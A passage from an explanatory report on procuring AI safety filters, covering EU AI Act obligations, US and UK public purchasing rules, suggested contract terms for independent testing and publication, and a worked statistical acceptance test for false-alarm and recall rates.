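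Schnurr also recommends letting suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, so that the duty doesn't reach companies that never meant to serve that market. Article 25(4) contains no such exception. If regulators accepted one, a filter vendor could avoid most requests by adding a sentence to its standard contract. Schnurr would still apply the duty to a vendor that knowingly supplied a high-risk system. His paper belongs to a series that had support or input from several companies, including Microsoft, which sells a filter, but he is solely responsible for its conclusions.

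The Act exempts components, other than general-purpose models, that a supplier offers to the public under a free and open-source license. A company that builds its product on a free open-weight filter may therefore have to rely on whatever the developer has published.

Buyers can't rely on these duties yet. According to DLA Piper, the EU postponed them in July 2026, and they will apply from December 2, 2027, to uses such as employment and education, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products covered by certain EU product laws. The hospital's billing chatbot probably won't count as high-risk, but a system that decides which emergency patients to treat first would. The text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also covers companies outside the EU that sell their systems there, so an American recruiting company selling there would have to comply.

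A different part of the Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Outsiders have begun to check these summaries. *Nova 2 Lite* (2026), from AIAL, an AI accountability lab in Dublin, scored Amazon's summary on criteria including clarity, completeness and usefulness. But a filter that can only sort messages into categories is very unlikely to count as a general-purpose model, however much computing went into it, because the European Commission's guidelines exclude models that can do only a narrow set of tasks.

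The language model underneath a filter may well count, and its developer would then have to publish a summary. The summary could reveal some overlap with public test sets, but it wouldn't cover the labelled messages that the vendor added later to turn the model into a filter. Those messages are the more likely source of contamination.

The EU law with the most immediate effect on filters concerns sexual images. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that can foreseeably produce sexual images of people without their consent, or images of child abuse, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists guardrails and filters among the possible safeguards, and its introductory text says safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the risk. The duty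 falls on the provider of the image generator, so a provider that relies on a bought filter has a strong reason to ask the vendor for recall figures. A claim of "up to 88%" would be weak evidence that the filter meets this standard.

### Government purchasing rules

Governments are large enough customers to change what vendors offer. The US Office of Management and Budget issued *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) in April 2025. It encourages federal agencies to test products before choosing one, where practical. It also advises them to keep the right to monitor performance during the contract and to require notice before a vendor adds new AI features. Any buyer of a filter would want similar terms. The memorandum is mainly meant to protect the agency, though, so the right to publish results would still depend on the contract.

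A second memorandum, M-26-04, followed in December 2025. It requires contracts for large language models to include two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies must also obtain basic documents, including an acceptable use policy and a model, system or data card. A filter that returns only verdicts doesn't fit the definition of a language model well, so an agency buying such a filter separately may have to ask for a card on its own initiative.

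In Britain, the government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) warn public bodies against black-box algorithms and dependence on one supplier, and advise them to plan for testing throughout a system's life. The guidelines don't set a pass mark or override a vendor's terms. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish a record of certain AI tools, including ones that deal directly with the public, and the form has fields for the model's performance and data. A department's chatbot would normally need a record, but the department could describe the chatbot as a whole without giving separate figures for its filter.

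Government contracts can still start from a vendor's standard form. In its agreement for US public bodies that buy through a reseller, Google Cloud promises that for 60 days its services will perform substantially as the accompanying written materials describe. If those materials give no recall or false positive rate, a filter could miss half of all attacks without clearly breaking the promise. A published error rate would give the buyer a specific figure to enforce.

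The same agreement acknowledges that a public customer may have to release information under freedom of information laws. If a city tests a filter and writes a report, a journalist or a rival vendor could request the report. The city could probably withhold technical secrets the vendor supplied, but it would have a weaker case for withholding error rates it measured itself.

### Terms to put in the contract

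Existing benchmark clauses range from conditional permission to an outright ban, so a buyer that wants an independent test should settle the terms before signing. The wording below is only a starting point for a lawyer.

| Subject | Possible wording | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The customer may test the product with lawful messages, including attempts to get past it. | Tests can look like attacks. |
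| Outside evaluators | The customer may give an evaluator of its choice access to its account for this purpose. | The evaluator may work for a competitor. |
| Publication | The customer and the evaluator may publish the method and results. The vendor has two weeks to identify trade secrets, which do not include error rates. | A flawed test could damage sales. |
| Test messages | The vendor will not train on test messages and will delete them on request. | The vendor needs logs to investigate faults. |
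| Changes | The vendor will give 30 days' notice of any change to detection and keep the old version available for 90 days. | New attacks may need an immediate response. |
| Failure | If the product fails the agreed test and the vendor can't fix it within 30 days, the customer may leave and recover prepaid fees. | The customer may have chosen bad settings. |

Most of the objections are easy to answer. The customer can tell the vendor which account it will use for testing and exclude evaluators who work for a direct competitor. The vendor can respond publicly to a test it considers flawed.

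The objection to a notice period is stronger, because no customer would want to wait 30 days for a fix after attackers found a new way past a filter. The contract could let the vendor make urgent changes at once if it tells customers the same day and lets them repeat the acceptance test.

Leaving and getting a refund is a more realistic remedy than suing for damages. Google Cloud's public-sector agreement excludes most claims for lost revenue and goodwill, and limits most others to the fees from the previous 12 months. A filter's fees may be very small compared with the harm from a successful attack. The agreement lets customers leave for any reason on 30 days' notice, but they remain bound by any spending commitment.

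The negotiated terms also have to override the vendor's standard ones. Google Cloud's agreement incorporates other terms by web link. An amendment to the agreement must be in writing, state that it amends the agreement and be signed by the customer and the reseller, so an encouraging email from a salesperson wouldn't be enough.

### An acceptance test

A clause about failure must define it. Suppose the hospital wants a filter that blocks less than 1% of harmless messages. It collects 1,050 harmless prompts that resemble its patients' messages, and agrees with the vendor that the filter passes the test if it blocks five or fewer of them.

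A filter with a true false positive rate of exactly 1% would flag 10 or 11 of the prompts on average. If *q* is the true rate, the chance of five or fewer flags is

*P* = Σ C(1050, *k*) × *q*^*k* × (1 − *q*)^(1050 − *k*), for *k* from 0 to 5

where C(1050, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* prompts out of 1,050. At a rate of 1%, *P* is just under 5%, so a pass supports a rate below 1% at 95% confidence. The table shows how other filters would do.

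| True false positive rate | Average number of false alarms | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2.1 | 98% |
| 0.3% | 3.2 | 90% |
| 0.5% | 5.3 | 57% |
| 1% | 10.5 | 5% |
| 2% | 21 | Less than 0.01% |

The test protects the hospital well but puts the vendor at a disadvantage. A filter with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would fail more than four times in ten. If the test used 2,550 prompts and allowed up to 17 false alarms, the same filter would pass about nine times in ten, and a filter at 1% would pass only about one time in 20. The vendor might reasonably offer to pay for the extra prompts.

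A filter that never flags anything would get a perfect score on this test, and a filter that flags everything would get a perfect score on a test of recall alone. The hospital therefore needs to measure false positives and recall at the same settings. If it also sends 200 harmful messages and the filter catches at least 161, the result supports a recall above 75% at 95% confidence. A filter with a true recall of 85% would meet that threshold about 97% of the time.

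The average can also hide poor performance for one group of patients. Suppose 945 of the harmless prompts are in English and 105 in Spanish, and the filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of the English ones and 3% of the Spanish ones. It would still pass the test about 77% of the time. If the hospital cares about the rate for Spanish speakers, it needs about 1,050 Spanish prompts as well.

The vendor and buyer should agree on the labels, settings and pass mark before anyone sees a result. They should also limit retests, because a filter with a true rate of 1% has a 14% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts, even if the vendor changes nothing. A retest after a fix should use new prompts.

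Any fixed pass mark gives the vendor a reason to stop improving once it reaches that mark. The mark may also be set at the wrong level. On a chatbot that gets 10,000 harmless messages a day, a false-alarm rate just below 1% would still block nearly 100 of them. Showing that the rate is below 0.1%, with the same five false alarms allowed, would take about 10,500 prompts. Buyers also differ in how many false alarms they would accept for higher recall, so one standard pass mark would not suit them all.

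### Buyers without bargaining power

A small clinic that pays a few hundred dollars a month can't expect a vendor to rewrite its contract, but it can run a smaller test during a free trial and choose a different product if the result is bad. If the filter flags none of 300 harmless prompts, the clinic has evidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1%. However, a filter with a rate of 0.5% would flag at least one prompt, and so fail the test, almost four times in five.

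Small buyers could also negotiate together. Hospitals often buy supplies through purchasing groups, and such a group could ask for one set of testing terms and pay for one evaluation. Google Cloud's public-sector agreement suggests that vendors adjust their terms for a large enough block of customers. It refers to federal purchasing clauses, and several of its numbered sections are blank, presumably because Google removed ordinary commercial terms that public bodies can't accept.

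The right to publish test results is the contract term most useful to those outside the contract, but only larger buyers are likely to get it. A vendor may offer a large hospital group a discount to drop that clause. The group would lose little by accepting because it would still have its own results, but a small clinic would not have access to them.
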